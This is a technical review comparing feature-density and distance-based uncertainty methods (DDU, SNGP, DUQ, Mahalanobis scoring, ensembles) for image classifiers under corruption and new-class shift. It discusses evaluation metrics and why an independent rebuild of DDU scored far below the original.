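# Testing Feature-Density Uncertainty Methods Under Dataset Shift

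## The methods compared and the kinds of dataset shift

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers usually train and test it on images from one collection. A good score on such a test is a poor predictor of how well the classifier will do on pictures taken in fog, through a dirty lens, or of objects missing from the list. Such differences between the training data and the data a model is later used on are called dataset shift. Uncertainty estimation gives each prediction a number that should be higher when the prediction is less reliable, so that a person or another system can take over.

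The established way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and compare their outputs, which multiplies the computation. Another family of methods uses one network and one forward pass (one run of the image through the layers). Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, named these deterministic uncertainty methods because the network's weights stay fixed, whereas some other approaches draw them at random. The best-known one that relies on feature density is Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU). Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* and reported that it performs about as well as an ensemble on several benchmarks.

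### Features, logits and two sources of uncertainty

Most of a classifier's layers form a feature extractor, which turns the pixels of an image into a list of numbers called features. A final linear layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the values are positive and add up to one. Dividing all the logits by the same number, called the temperature, before this step makes the probabilities flatter or sharper without changing the ranking of the classes.

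Softmax entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over the classes, measures how widely the probabilities are spread. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. A softmax classifier already computes these probabilities, so entropy takes almost no extra computation, and any other method has to perform better to be worth using.

A prediction may be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a scrawled digit can look like either a 1 or a 7, and more training data will not resolve which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data reduces it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a network trained on 100 dogs and a single cat. It fails on many cats, and training it on more cat pictures fixes this. However,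 Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the choice of model and features.

Softmax entropy is better at measuring ambiguity than lack of data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation. A logit depends on where an image's features lie relative to the boundaries between classes. If the features are far from all the training data but also far from every boundary, the softmax output will be confident. A measure of unfamiliarity should instead depend on the distance to the training data.

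### Feature collapse and the two-sided distance condition

Distances between raw pixels mean little, so these methods measure distance or density among the features. This works only if unfamiliar images have unfamiliar features, which ordinary training does not guarantee. A classifier is trained to separate the known classes, so it may discard details that don't help with that, including those that mark an image as unfamiliar. Unfamiliar inputs can then end up with the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse.

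van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it with two blobs of points in a plane, one per class, and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network squeezes the whole plane onto a single line. One marked point, which began well away from both blobs, ends up on top of one class's features, and no measurement made afterwards can tell it from the real members. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) keeps this apart from neural collapse, the tendency of images of the same class to end up with nearly identical features. Tight clusters of familiar images need not hurt a density method. The damage comes when unfamiliar images fall inside them.

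The usual remedy is a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, condition on the feature extractor f. For any two inputs x and x′ at distance d(x, x′),

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), with 0 < L₁ < L₂.

The lower bound enforces sensitivity by requiring different inputs to have different features, which prevents collapse. The upper bound enforces smoothness, so a trivial change in the pixels cannot change the features much.

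Spectral normalization supplies the upper bound. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At each training step, the procedure estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen bound c, scales the matrix down so that the norm equals c. The lower bound comes from the residual architecture, in which each block maps its input x to x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most α < 1, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs, and the block multiplies their distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. These factors multiply across blocks, so the guarantee is loose even in theory. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the distance between two inputs may shrink to about a thousandth or grow about 58-fold.

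Liu and colleagues consider strict preservation of distance impossible, since a network has fewer features than an image has pixels, and probably undesirable, since a tight bound pushes every block towards copying its input. In practice, users therefore loosen the bound further by setting c above 1. Mukhoti and colleagues chose 3 for one set of experiments, and the software package described in *probly* (2026) uses 6 for one of its methods. At such values α can exceed 1, which makes the lower bound 1 − α negative and so uninformative. Batch normalization, a common layer type that rescales the features during training, can also stretch distances. van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these layers can do so up to about 12-fold in trained residual networks, so they bounded these layers as well, where earlier work had bounded only the convolutions.

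It is also hard to choose which distance the network should preserve for images. Spectral normalization corresponds to Euclidean distance, as Postels and colleagues note, but shifting a striped shirt by a few pixels can change an image more in Euclidean distance than replacing one small animal with another on the same lawn. For all these reasons, spectral normalization encourages the two-sided condition but does not guarantee it.

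### DDU and Mahalanobis scoring

DDU starts with a residual network that has spectral normalization and two small changes meant to make it more sensitive. To shrink the image on its shortcut path, a standard residual network keeps only the top-left pixel of each two-by-two patch, while DDU averages the patch. DDU also replaces the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that multiplies them by 0.01. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss and no examples of unfamiliar images.

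Once training ends, DDU runs the training images through the network one more time and collects their feature vectors. For each class y it computes the mean vector μ, the covariance matrix S and the class's share of the training set, q(y). The mean is the centre of the class's cloud of features, and the covariance describes the cloud's shape: how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. This fits one Gaussian to each class, a procedure called Gaussian discriminant analysis. For a new image with features z, the density is

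q(z) = Σ q(z|y) q(y), summed over the classes y,

where, up to a constant, log q(z|y) = −½ (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) − ½ log det S.

The first term of the logarithm is the squared distance from the class centre, measured in units of the class's spread in each direction. The second term lowers the density of classes that spread widely. A low q(z) means the image resembles no class in the training set, so low density corresponds to high uncertainty. In the Wide ResNet of van Amersfoort and colleagues, the feature vector has 640 entries, so each class's covariance matrix has 205,120 separate numbers. If a class has too few images, its matrix has no inverse.

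DDU keeps the softmax layer, which provides the second score. It checks density first. If density is low, DDU treats the image as novel and its softmax output as untrustworthy. If density is high, it uses softmax entropy to separate ambiguous images, which have high entropy, from clear ones, which have low entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues set the cut-off for low density using the densities of the training images.

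The Gaussians also imply class probabilities, but DDU takes its probabilities from the softmax instead. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that a mixture with one Gaussian per class generally cannot provide both good class probabilities and a good density, because the first requires maximizing the likelihood of the labels given the features and the second requires maximizing the likelihood of the features. This separation has two drawbacks. Density does not distinguish ambiguous familiar images from clear ones, so an image halfway between a cat and a dog may have a fairly high density and still be likely to be misclassified. And because the density never enters the softmax, DDU's class probabilities do not become less confident when an image is unfamiliar.

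Mahalanobis scoring, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the method most similar to DDU. Both fit a mean to each class, but Mahalanobis scoring uses one covariance matrix for all classes. Its score is the distance to the nearest class mean, calculated with that shared matrix, so it measures distance the same way for a varied class as for a uniform one. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Mahalanobis scoring estimates its matrix from all the training images, while DDU estimates each of its ten matrices from 5,000. Instead of constraining the feature space, the original method relied on three aids that DDU drops: small perturbations of the input, a combination of scores from several layers, and tuning on held-out unfamiliar images.

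### Distance in the output layer: DUQ and SNGP

Two earlier methods use distance in the classifier's last layer. One is DUQ, from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), which replaces the softmax with one centre per class and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest centre. It uses a penalty on the network's gradients to encourage the two-sided condition, and this penalty is slower to compute than spectral normalization.

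*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process). Liu and colleagues motivate it with a worst-case argument, which assumes that images outside the training domain could have any labels. Under a broad family of scoring rules, the best a classifier can then do is use its learned probabilities inside the domain and give every class the same probability outside it. This requires an output layer whose certainty decreases with distance from the training data.

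A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which a kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. SNGP uses the kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) for feature vectors h and h′. This kernel approaches zero as the points move apart, so the variance of a prediction is small near the training data and rises to a maximum far away. The exact calculation inverts a matrix with one row for every training image, so the work grows with the cube of the number of images. SNGP uses two approximations to avoid this calculation.

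SNGP replaces the kernel with random Fourier features. It multiplies the features h by a fixed random matrix W, adds a fixed random vector b and takes cosines: φ = √(2σ²/D) cos(Wh + b), where D is the number of random features and σ² is the scale of the kernel. Inner products of these vectors approximate the kernel, so an ordinary linear layer on top of φ, with learned weights β, approximates the Gaussian process. SNGP gets the variance from a Laplace approximation, which treats β as Gaussian around its trained values, with a covariance matrix C accumulated during the last pass through the training data. The variance for a new image is v = φᵀCφ, which is small in directions that the training images cover well and large elsewhere.

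To turn this variance v into predicted probabilities, SNGP divides the logits by √(1 + λv), with λ usually π/8, and applies the softmax. The variance acts as a temperature that differs from image to image. If the logits of two classes differ by 4, the likelier class gets a probability of 98% at zero variance and 86% at a variance of 10. The implementation in *probly* uses 1,024 random features and averages over 100 random draws of the logits instead of using this formula. Both approaches pass the image through the network once.

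Unlike DDU's probabilities, SNGP's therefore respond to unfamiliarity, but they combine it with ambiguity in a single number. A separate objection, from Van Amersfoort and colleagues, is that with any finite number of random features, the variance shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, even in regions that contain no training data.

### Deep ensembles and MC dropout

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Each settles on a different solution, and the ensemble averages their probabilities. The entropy of the average is the predictive entropy, which decomposes as follows:

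predictive entropy = mutual information + average entropy of the members.

Mutual information measures how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. If two networks both assign 50% to each of two classes, the predictive entropy is log 2 and the mutual information is zero, because the networks make the same prediction. If one network is certain of the first class and the other of the second, the average prediction is still 50% for each class and the predictive entropy is still log 2, but all of it is mutual information. Predictive entropy thus includes uncertainty from both ambiguous images and lack of data, while mutual information is used to measure only the latter.

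Mukhoti and colleagues use the decomposition to argue against relying on the softmax entropy of one network. If two images have the same predictive entropy but the first has higher mutual information, the members' average entropy must be lower for the first. At least one member, used alone, would therefore rank the first image as safer, even though it is the less familiar one. Liu and colleagues point out that ensembles can fail too, because if all the members are confidently wrong in the same way far from the training data, their average is also confidently wrong.

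MC dropout uses a single network to produce something like an ensemble. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. MC dropout also does this at test time and averages the outputs of several passes, so it needs less training and storage than an ensemble but just as many passes.

### Corrupted images and new classes

Under covariate shift the inputs change and the correct labels do not: a photograph of a ship in heavy snow still shows a ship. The standard test sets come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-C and its small counterpart CIFAR-10-C. Each applies 15 types of corruption to existing evaluation images:

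- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption has five levels of severity, so each image has 75 corrupted versions. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its 50,000 validation images produce 3.75 million corrupted ones. The designers intended the sets only for testing, since the corruptions would hardly be a shift for a network trained on them.

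The severity levels let a tester track both accuracy and uncertainty as an image degrades, but not all studies use every level. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for example, tests only at level five. The number of corruptions is not always 15 either. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts 19 in the CIFAR version, so two averages "over all corruptions" may cover different sets. The survey adds that these artificial corruptions do not completely cover real-world variation.

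Inputs from new classes pose a different problem, because the classifier can only choose among its training classes and is therefore always wrong. Some new classes are far from the training classes. For a classifier trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, the usual example is SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Near-OOD (out-of-distribution) inputs belong to new classes that closely resemble the training classes. For CIFAR-10, they usually come from CIFAR-100, a related dataset whose 100 classes include "pickup truck", while CIFAR-10 has only "truck".

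The reasoning behind the distance-based methods fits the pickup poorly. Liu and colleagues concede that their worst-case argument does not cover it, because favouring "truck" is sensible and equal probabilities for all ten classes would be too cautious. Density has a similar problem. A smooth feature extractor should give similar images similar features, so a pickup's features may be close to those of trucks even without feature collapse.

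## Choosing what to measure: novelty, errors or probabilities

The claim that DDU performs about as well as an ensemble rests mainly on tests of novelty detection, which means distinguishing inputs outside the training distribution from familiar ones. The tester trains a classifier on one dataset, shows it test images from that dataset mixed with images from another, and checks whether the foreign images get higher uncertainty scores. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the result as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0, though many papers multiply the figure by 100. In novelty detection, the positives are the foreign images, and whether the classifier labels an image correctly does not affect the AUROC.

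### DDU's original results

For their main comparison, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table gives the novelty AUROC, multiplied by 100, with SVHN house numbers as the foreign images.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44 | 77.42 |
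| DUQ | 93.71 | training did not converge |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 85.71 |
| DDU | 97.86 | 87.53 |
| Five-network ensemble, predictive entropy | 97.73 | 79.54 |
| Five-network ensemble, mutual information | 97.18 | 77.00 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU's lead of 0.13 over the ensemble is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, so the two are effectively tied. With three other architectures the gap is also under half a point. When the out-of-distribution images come from CIFAR-100 instead of SVHN, the ensemble keeps a small lead. On CIFAR-100, DDU is eight points ahead, but the ensemble's members lacked spectral normalization. When Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU's components separately, spectral normalization alone raised one network's softmax-entropy score from 77.42 to 85.37. A fairer comparison would have included an ensemble of spectrally normalized networks. SVHN is also an odd choice for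 showing the benefit of DDU's separate covariance matrices, because it is the only out-of-distribution dataset on which a single shared matrix, as in Mahalanobis scoring, did better.

The ImageNet results need more care because they differ between versions of the paper. The foreign images come from ImageNet-O, a set from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. Its makers chose images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which works against softmax entropy. In the 2021 version, Mukhoti and colleagues report 59.4 for DDU on a ResNet-50, against 50.7 for softmax entropy and 55.5 for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble. In the later conference version, the same methods score 71.3, 51.4 and 62.4. The ResNet-50's accuracy and calibration figures are identical in both versions, which suggests that the classifiers stayed the same and something in the novelty test changed.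 DDU comes first in both, but its lead over the ensemble grows from about four points to about nine. With VGG-16, an architecture without residual connections, the ensemble wins in both versions.

Two other experiments were closer to practical use. One was active learning, in which the uncertainty score picks the images a person labels next. On handwritten digits, a classifier needed 160 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy when DDU's density picked them, 155 with an ensemble's mutual information and 245 with softmax entropy. When the pool consisted mostly of ambiguous digits, the classifier reached 70% with 240 images picked by DDU, but never got past about 50% with softmax entropy, which kept picking the ambiguous ones. This is good evidence that density and ambiguity are separate quantities, as the design of DDU assumes.

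In the other experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues did measure errors. The task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They measured how often the model's pixel predictions were correct when it was certain, and how often it was uncertain when they were wrong. DDU beat softmax entropy, MC dropout and a three-network ensemble on both measures. The images came from the ordinary Pascal VOC validation set, so the result covers only familiar images and leaves open whether density still identifies errors after the images change.

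### What the CIFAR-10-C curves measure

Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on corrupted images, but their curves show how well a score detects corruption, so they do not supply the missing evidence. Mukhoti and colleagues plot AUROC against the five severity levels of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the types of corruption, for four architectures. They list CIFAR-10-C with SVHN among the foreign datasets, so the positives are all the corrupted images, including those the classifier gets right, and the negatives are all the clean ones, including those it gets wrong.

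The plots favour DDU when read as novelty results. Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU's density outperformed SNGP and softmax entropy on all four architectures (Wide-ResNet-28-10, ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121) and was often on a par with the ensemble, scored by predictive entropy. The plots have no accompanying table, but their vertical axes run from 0.60 to about 0.90 for the Wide-ResNet and to about 0.85 for the other three, so even at the highest severity the average is well below the 0.98 that DDU reached on house numbers.

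The average also hides large differences between corruptions. In the separate plots for changed brightness, the scale ends at 0.66 or lower for every architecture, so no method could reliably tell a brightened image from a clean one. For glass blur, the scale starts above 0.80. The brightness result is a failure if the goal is to detect any change in the camera, but if the goal is to catch wrong predictions, judging it requires knowing how many brightened images the classifier got wrong, which the curves don't show.

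### Three targets and their measures

An uncertainty score can be meant to detect novelty, rank errors or give correct probabilities. Error ranking means giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than right ones. Like novelty detection, it is measured by AUROC, but with wrong predictions as the positives and right ones as the negatives, so an AUROC in a results table is ambiguous unless the reader knows what the positives are. Postels and colleagues point out that ranking a classifier's errors requires taking that classifier into account, while a detector can do well on novelty without doing so. Two methods with different classifiers therefore have different sets of errors to rank, so their error AUROCs are comparable only if their accuracies are similar.

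Postels and colleagues add a measure based on accuracy. Sort the N predictions from most to least certain and let F(q) be the accuracy within the most certain fraction q. Let F_R(q) be the same quantity for a random order, which on average is just the overall accuracy. The area under the lift curve is then

AULC = −1 + Σ s · F(q)/F_R(q), summed over the fractions q = s, 2s, …, 1,

with step width s = 1/N. A random order gives zero, and an order that puts the errors among the most certain predictions gives a negative value. The highest possible AULC depends on accuracy. For ten predictions it is 0.21 with two errors and 0.65 with five. To make models comparable, Postels and colleagues divide the AULC by that of a perfect ordering, which puts every right prediction before every wrong one. The result, rAULC, is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

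Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the bins b,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc(b) their accuracy and conf(b) their average confidence. A bin that holds a tenth of the predictions, with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, adds 0.01 to the total.

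A classifier can be well calibrated but rank its errors poorly, or the reverse. If it is right on 90% of images and states 90% confidence for every one, its ECE is zero but its error AUROC is 0.5. Halving every confidence of a well-calibrated classifier ruins its calibration without changing the ranking.

### Why a density has no calibration error

ECE applies only to scores meant as probabilities of being correct, and a log density is not meant as one. It can take any value, and its size depends on arbitrary units. If someone doubled all 640 features of a Wide-ResNet and refitted the Gaussians, every log density would fall by 640 · log 2, or about 444, but the ranking of the images would not change. For this reason, Postels and colleagues did not use ECE and compared the methods by error ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores. Of the deterministic methods they tested, only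 SNGP expresses uncertainty as probabilities.

There are two ways to calculate an ECE here, but neither measures the density itself. The first uses the class probabilities that the Gaussians imply, which are generally poorly calibrated. Mukhoti and colleagues show this on artificial data with three classes and 4% of the labels wrong, where the fitted Gaussians assign a point with an ambiguous label to one class with certainty. The second uses held-out labelled images to fit a curve that converts each density into a probability of error. The ECE then measures the curve as much as the density, and it holds only for images like those held out.

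The ECE of 0.85% that Mukhoti and colleagues report for DDU on CIFAR-10 therefore measures the calibration of its softmax probabilities after temperature scaling. An ordinary softmax network also had an ECE of 0.85%, while the ensemble had 0.76% and SNGP had 1.8%. These figures come from clean test images. A good novelty score does not guarantee that DDU's probabilities remain calibrated on corrupted images.

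### A worked example with ten images

Suppose a test set has six clean and four corrupted images, and the classifier gets one wrong in each group. A score that gives every corrupted image the same high value and every clean image the same low value detects corruption perfectly, so its novelty AUROC is 1.0.

The detector's error AUROC compares each of the two errors with each of the eight correct predictions, which makes 16 pairs. A pair earns one point if the error has the higher score and half a point if the scores tie. The corrupted error scores above the five correct clean images and ties with the three correct corrupted ones, for 6.5 points. The clean error ties with the five correct clean images and scores below the three corrupted ones, for 2.5 points. The total is 9 out of 16, or 0.56. The detector's rAULC, averaged over the possible orders of the tied images, is 0.14. By both measures,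 the detector is close to useless for finding errors, even though it detects corruption perfectly.

A score that flags only the two errors has an error AUROC and rAULC of 1.0. Its novelty AUROC is computed over 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of corrupted and clean images, with ties counting as half a point. The flagged corrupted image scores above five clean images and ties with the flagged clean one, for 5.5 points. Each of the other three corrupted images ties with five clean images and scores below the flagged clean one, for 2.5 points each. The total is 13 out of 24, or 0.54, which is barely better than guessing by the measure used in the CIFAR-10-C curves.

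The two targets become more similar as corruption causes more errors. With 5 errors in 100 clean images and 60 in 100 corrupted ones, a perfect corruption detector has an error AUROC of 0.81, because corruption now predicts errors well. If the test contains only corrupted images of one severity, the same detector gives every image the same score, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. Pooling clean images with all severities therefore partly rewards a method for detecting corruption, and testing on a single severity does so much less. Postels and colleagues compute both kinds of result.

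### Matching the target to the use

Novelty AUROC suits a system that has to reject inputs unlike its training data, regardless of what the classifier predicts for them. An animal classifier has no correct label for a photograph of a house number, and a laboratory may want to know that its scanner has changed even if the diagnoses are still correct. Active learning is a related case, since the images worth labelling are those unlike the ones already labelled.

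If the system may abstain and pass difficult images to a person, error ranking is the better target. A team that can review one image in ten needs that tenth to contain the most likely mistakes, but it doesn't need exact probabilities. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a novelty detector makes the system less available when it rejects shifted inputs that the classifier would have handled correctly, and less safe when it accepts familiar-looking inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the shifted inputs belong to new classes, rejecting them is always correct because the classifier cannot be right about them, but the problem with familiar-looking inputs remains.

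Setting a risk threshold requires calibrated probabilities. If a missed error costs fifty times as much as a human check, the system should send every image with an error probability above 2% to a person, but a ranking alone is not enough to identify those images. A developer can use held-out images to find the score that corresponds to 2%, but after a shift the same cut-off may miss a very different share of errors.

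Research papers have often mixed up these uses. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), most work on novelty detection gives catching the classifier's failures as its main purpose but tests how well methods detect distribution shift. It proposes that methods meant to detect a given classifier's errors be scored on those errors. The choice of test affects which methods look good. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which techniques tuned for novelty detection did comparatively poorly at detecting failures. Postels and colleagues similarly found that DDU ranked errors on corrupted images less well than softmax entropy did.

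Corrupted images, such as a ship in heavy snow, are especially easy to overlook because they fall between two research fields, novelty detection and misclassification detection. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) uses "novelty detection" to mean detecting new classes, as most of the literature does, and treats the inclusion of covariate shift as a wider definition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines misclassification detection as detecting errors on data from the training distribution.

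One remedy is to test images from known and new classes together and count each image from a new class as an error. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for this joint evaluation and notes that even a method designed to handle both misclassifications and outliers had been scored on each separately. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) had already plotted accuracy on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN while rejecting the most uncertain images, and DUQ and a five-network ensemble performed almost equally. However, the results of such a test depend on the mixture. SVHN supplied about 26,000 images and CIFAR-10 only 10,000, so even a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier would have been right on just 28% of them before any rejection. With so many SVHN images, the curve mostly reflects novelty detection again.

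### The argument that novelty detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that these methods are unsuited even to novelty detection. In its view, training on known classes alone does not prepare a classifier for this task, and feature collapse is only one reason. A feature-based score measures whether the features are unusual and an entropy-based score measures whether the label is in doubt, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

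Li and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classifies these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlap with those for cats, and Mahalanobis scoring detects the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. To show that the problem is not confined to small networks, they took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to separate familiar from foreign features, using labelled examples of both. Even with these labels, the classifier could not fully separate the harder foreign sets. They call the remaining errors irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

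Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given foreign dataset improved Mahalanobis scoring by more than ten points on average. But the useful directions differed between datasets, so a developer cannot choose them in advance without knowing what foreign data the model will receive.

The objection most relevant to DDU is that low density alone does not show that an input comes from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x comes from elsewhere increases with p(x | elsewhere)/p(x), and a density model of the training data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar points from a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign points from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the familiar points flags anything far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC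 of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower density to points further right and reaches 0.92, the best possible value.

The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then gradually blended the covariance matrices towards the identity matrix, which contains no information about the shape of the clusters. The fit to the familiar data got worse, but novelty detection steadily improved. By contrast, Mukhoti and colleagues had found that describing the clusters in more detail, with one matrix per class, usually improved detection. The two studies used different networks and foreign images, and Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on ordinary networks without the spectral normalization that DDU relies on. Their result shows that a better density fit need not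 improve novelty detection, but it does not establish how often this happens with DDU.

A similar objection applies to ensembles. Mutual information reflects uncertainty about which network fits the data, and this uncertainty shrinks as more images of the same kind are added to the training set, even though unfamiliar images remain just as common. Li and colleagues tested this with a Laplace approximation for the last layer of a network, similar to the one in SNGP, and found that detection got worse with more training data. They did not test a deep ensemble, so the evidence about ensembles is indirect.

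Larger models reduce the problem slowly. The largest model Li and colleagues tested, pre-trained on images from across the internet, still left an error of more than 5% that their linear classifier could not remove. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark of new-class images found in ImageNet's validation set, supports their finding with newer models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best combination of a supervised model and a score also accepted 64.4% of the new-class images. That combination used a variant of Mahalanobis scoring on a network with seven billion parameters.

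Balachandran (2026) comes closest to a reply, but describes the work in *Decodable but Not Detectable* as complementary to the critique. Some apparent failures of novelty detection are mistakes in the benchmark. On a set of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance, because the supposedly new class was among the training classes. When Balachandran removed that class and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no clear case of the same mistake, so such mistakes cannot explain the results of Li and colleagues. A similar gap remained after the correction. A classifier with access to labelled foreign examples separated them well in all 19 settings, and no detector without such access matched it.

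The critique applies most strongly to the claim that density or mutual information measures foreignness in general. A detector can still be useful where the foreign images happen to have unusual features, as house numbers do for DDU. Switching to error ranking does not solve the problem of the dogs, because when a network confidently calls a dog a cat, the error cannot be detected from its features or its entropy.

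For corrupted images, Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether detection is wanted. Designers build image classifiers to give the same prediction when a picture is noisy or slightly shifted, and a user would usually prefer a correct answer to a warning about the noise. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to be uncertain about foreign images, its accuracy on images with covariate shift fell by more than ten points. If a classifier is supposed to keep working in fog, the test should measure whether its uncertainty rises on the foggy images it gets wrong.

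## Rebuilding the methods and checking the copy

In 2022, Postels and colleagues tested their own copy of DDU and found it worse than softmax entropy at ranking errors. The copy also did badly at novelty detection, the task DDU was designed for. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN house numbers as the foreign images, its novelty AUROC was 0.663, while Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979. Its accuracy was also lower, at 88.4% compared with 95.97%. Either DDU is fragile or the copy was faulty, and the interpretation of the study's other DDU results depends on which is true.

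### Comparing the copy with the original

The figures of 0.979 and 95.97% come from a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a larger network than the one in the independent 2022 study, which its main text identifies as a ResNet-50. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50, so those results are a fairer comparison. The table compares them ("original") with the 2022 results ("rebuilt"), with AUROCs multiplied by 100.

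| Method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rebuilt | SVHN AUROC, original | SVHN AUROC, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 95.04 | 88.2 | 93.80 | not reported |
| DUQ | 94.05 | 86.0 | 93.14 | 84.3 |
| SNGP | 94.90 | 90.3 | 93.15 | 92.5 |
| DDU | 94.92 | 88.4 | 94.77 | 66.3 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 96.06 | 91.0 | 94.09 | 93.7 |

All the rebuilt classifiers are about five to eight points less accurate than the originals, so the shortfall comes from how Postels and colleagues trained their networks in general, not from DDU. The lower accuracy did little harm to novelty detection with SNGP and the ensemble, whose AUROCs are within a point of the original values. DUQ's AUROC fell by about nine points and DDU's fell by 28.

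The CIFAR-100 results also count against low accuracy as the reason the copy failed on the easier dataset. On CIFAR-100, the rebuilt DDU was 18 points less accurate than the original (60.9% against 79.3%), but it still worked tolerably. Its AUROC on SVHN was only about six points lower (80.9 against 87.3), and it beat the rebuilt ensemble, which scored 74.1, just as the original DDU had beaten the original ensemble.

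Chance is also a poor explanation for the gap between the original and rebuilt scores. The rebuilt DDU's score on CIFAR-10 had a large standard deviation of 7.3 points over five training runs, but the original score is almost four standard deviations above the rebuilt average.

### What the differences can explain

The study's main text and runtime measurements refer to a ResNet-50, but its appendix describes a ResNet-18 with 100 features for CIFAR-10. A standard ResNet-18 produces 512 features, and reducing them to 100 discards most of the directions in which an unfamiliar image could differ from familiar ones, which could harm a density method. However, Postels and colleagues used 100 features for every method, including MIR, which trains the classifier to reconstruct its input as well as label it. MIR also fits one Gaussian per class, and it reached 91.6 on SVHN, so neither the small number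 of features nor the use of Gaussians can by itself explain DDU's 66.3.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained DDU for 350 epochs (passes through the training set) using stochastic gradient descent with a starting learning rate of 0.1. The rebuilt version was trained for 400 epochs using the Adam optimizer with a starting learning rate of 0.001 and a dropout rate of 0.3. Its training images were randomly flipped and varied in brightness and contrast, but the appendix does not list random crops, a standard part of CIFAR training. These choices could easily lower accuracy by several points. The brightness and contrast changes also exposed every method during training to versions of two corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

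The copy used a spectral-normalization bound of 7, which constrains the feature extractor less tightly than the bound of 3 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported for one set of experiments. The description of the copy also leaves out DDU's averaging shortcut and modified activation function. But when Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks without these safeguards, a Wide-ResNet with no spectral normalization still scored 96.1 on SVHN, and a VGG-16 with neither spectral normalization nor residual connections scored 89.3. So the looser bound is unlikely to have lowered the score by 28 points.

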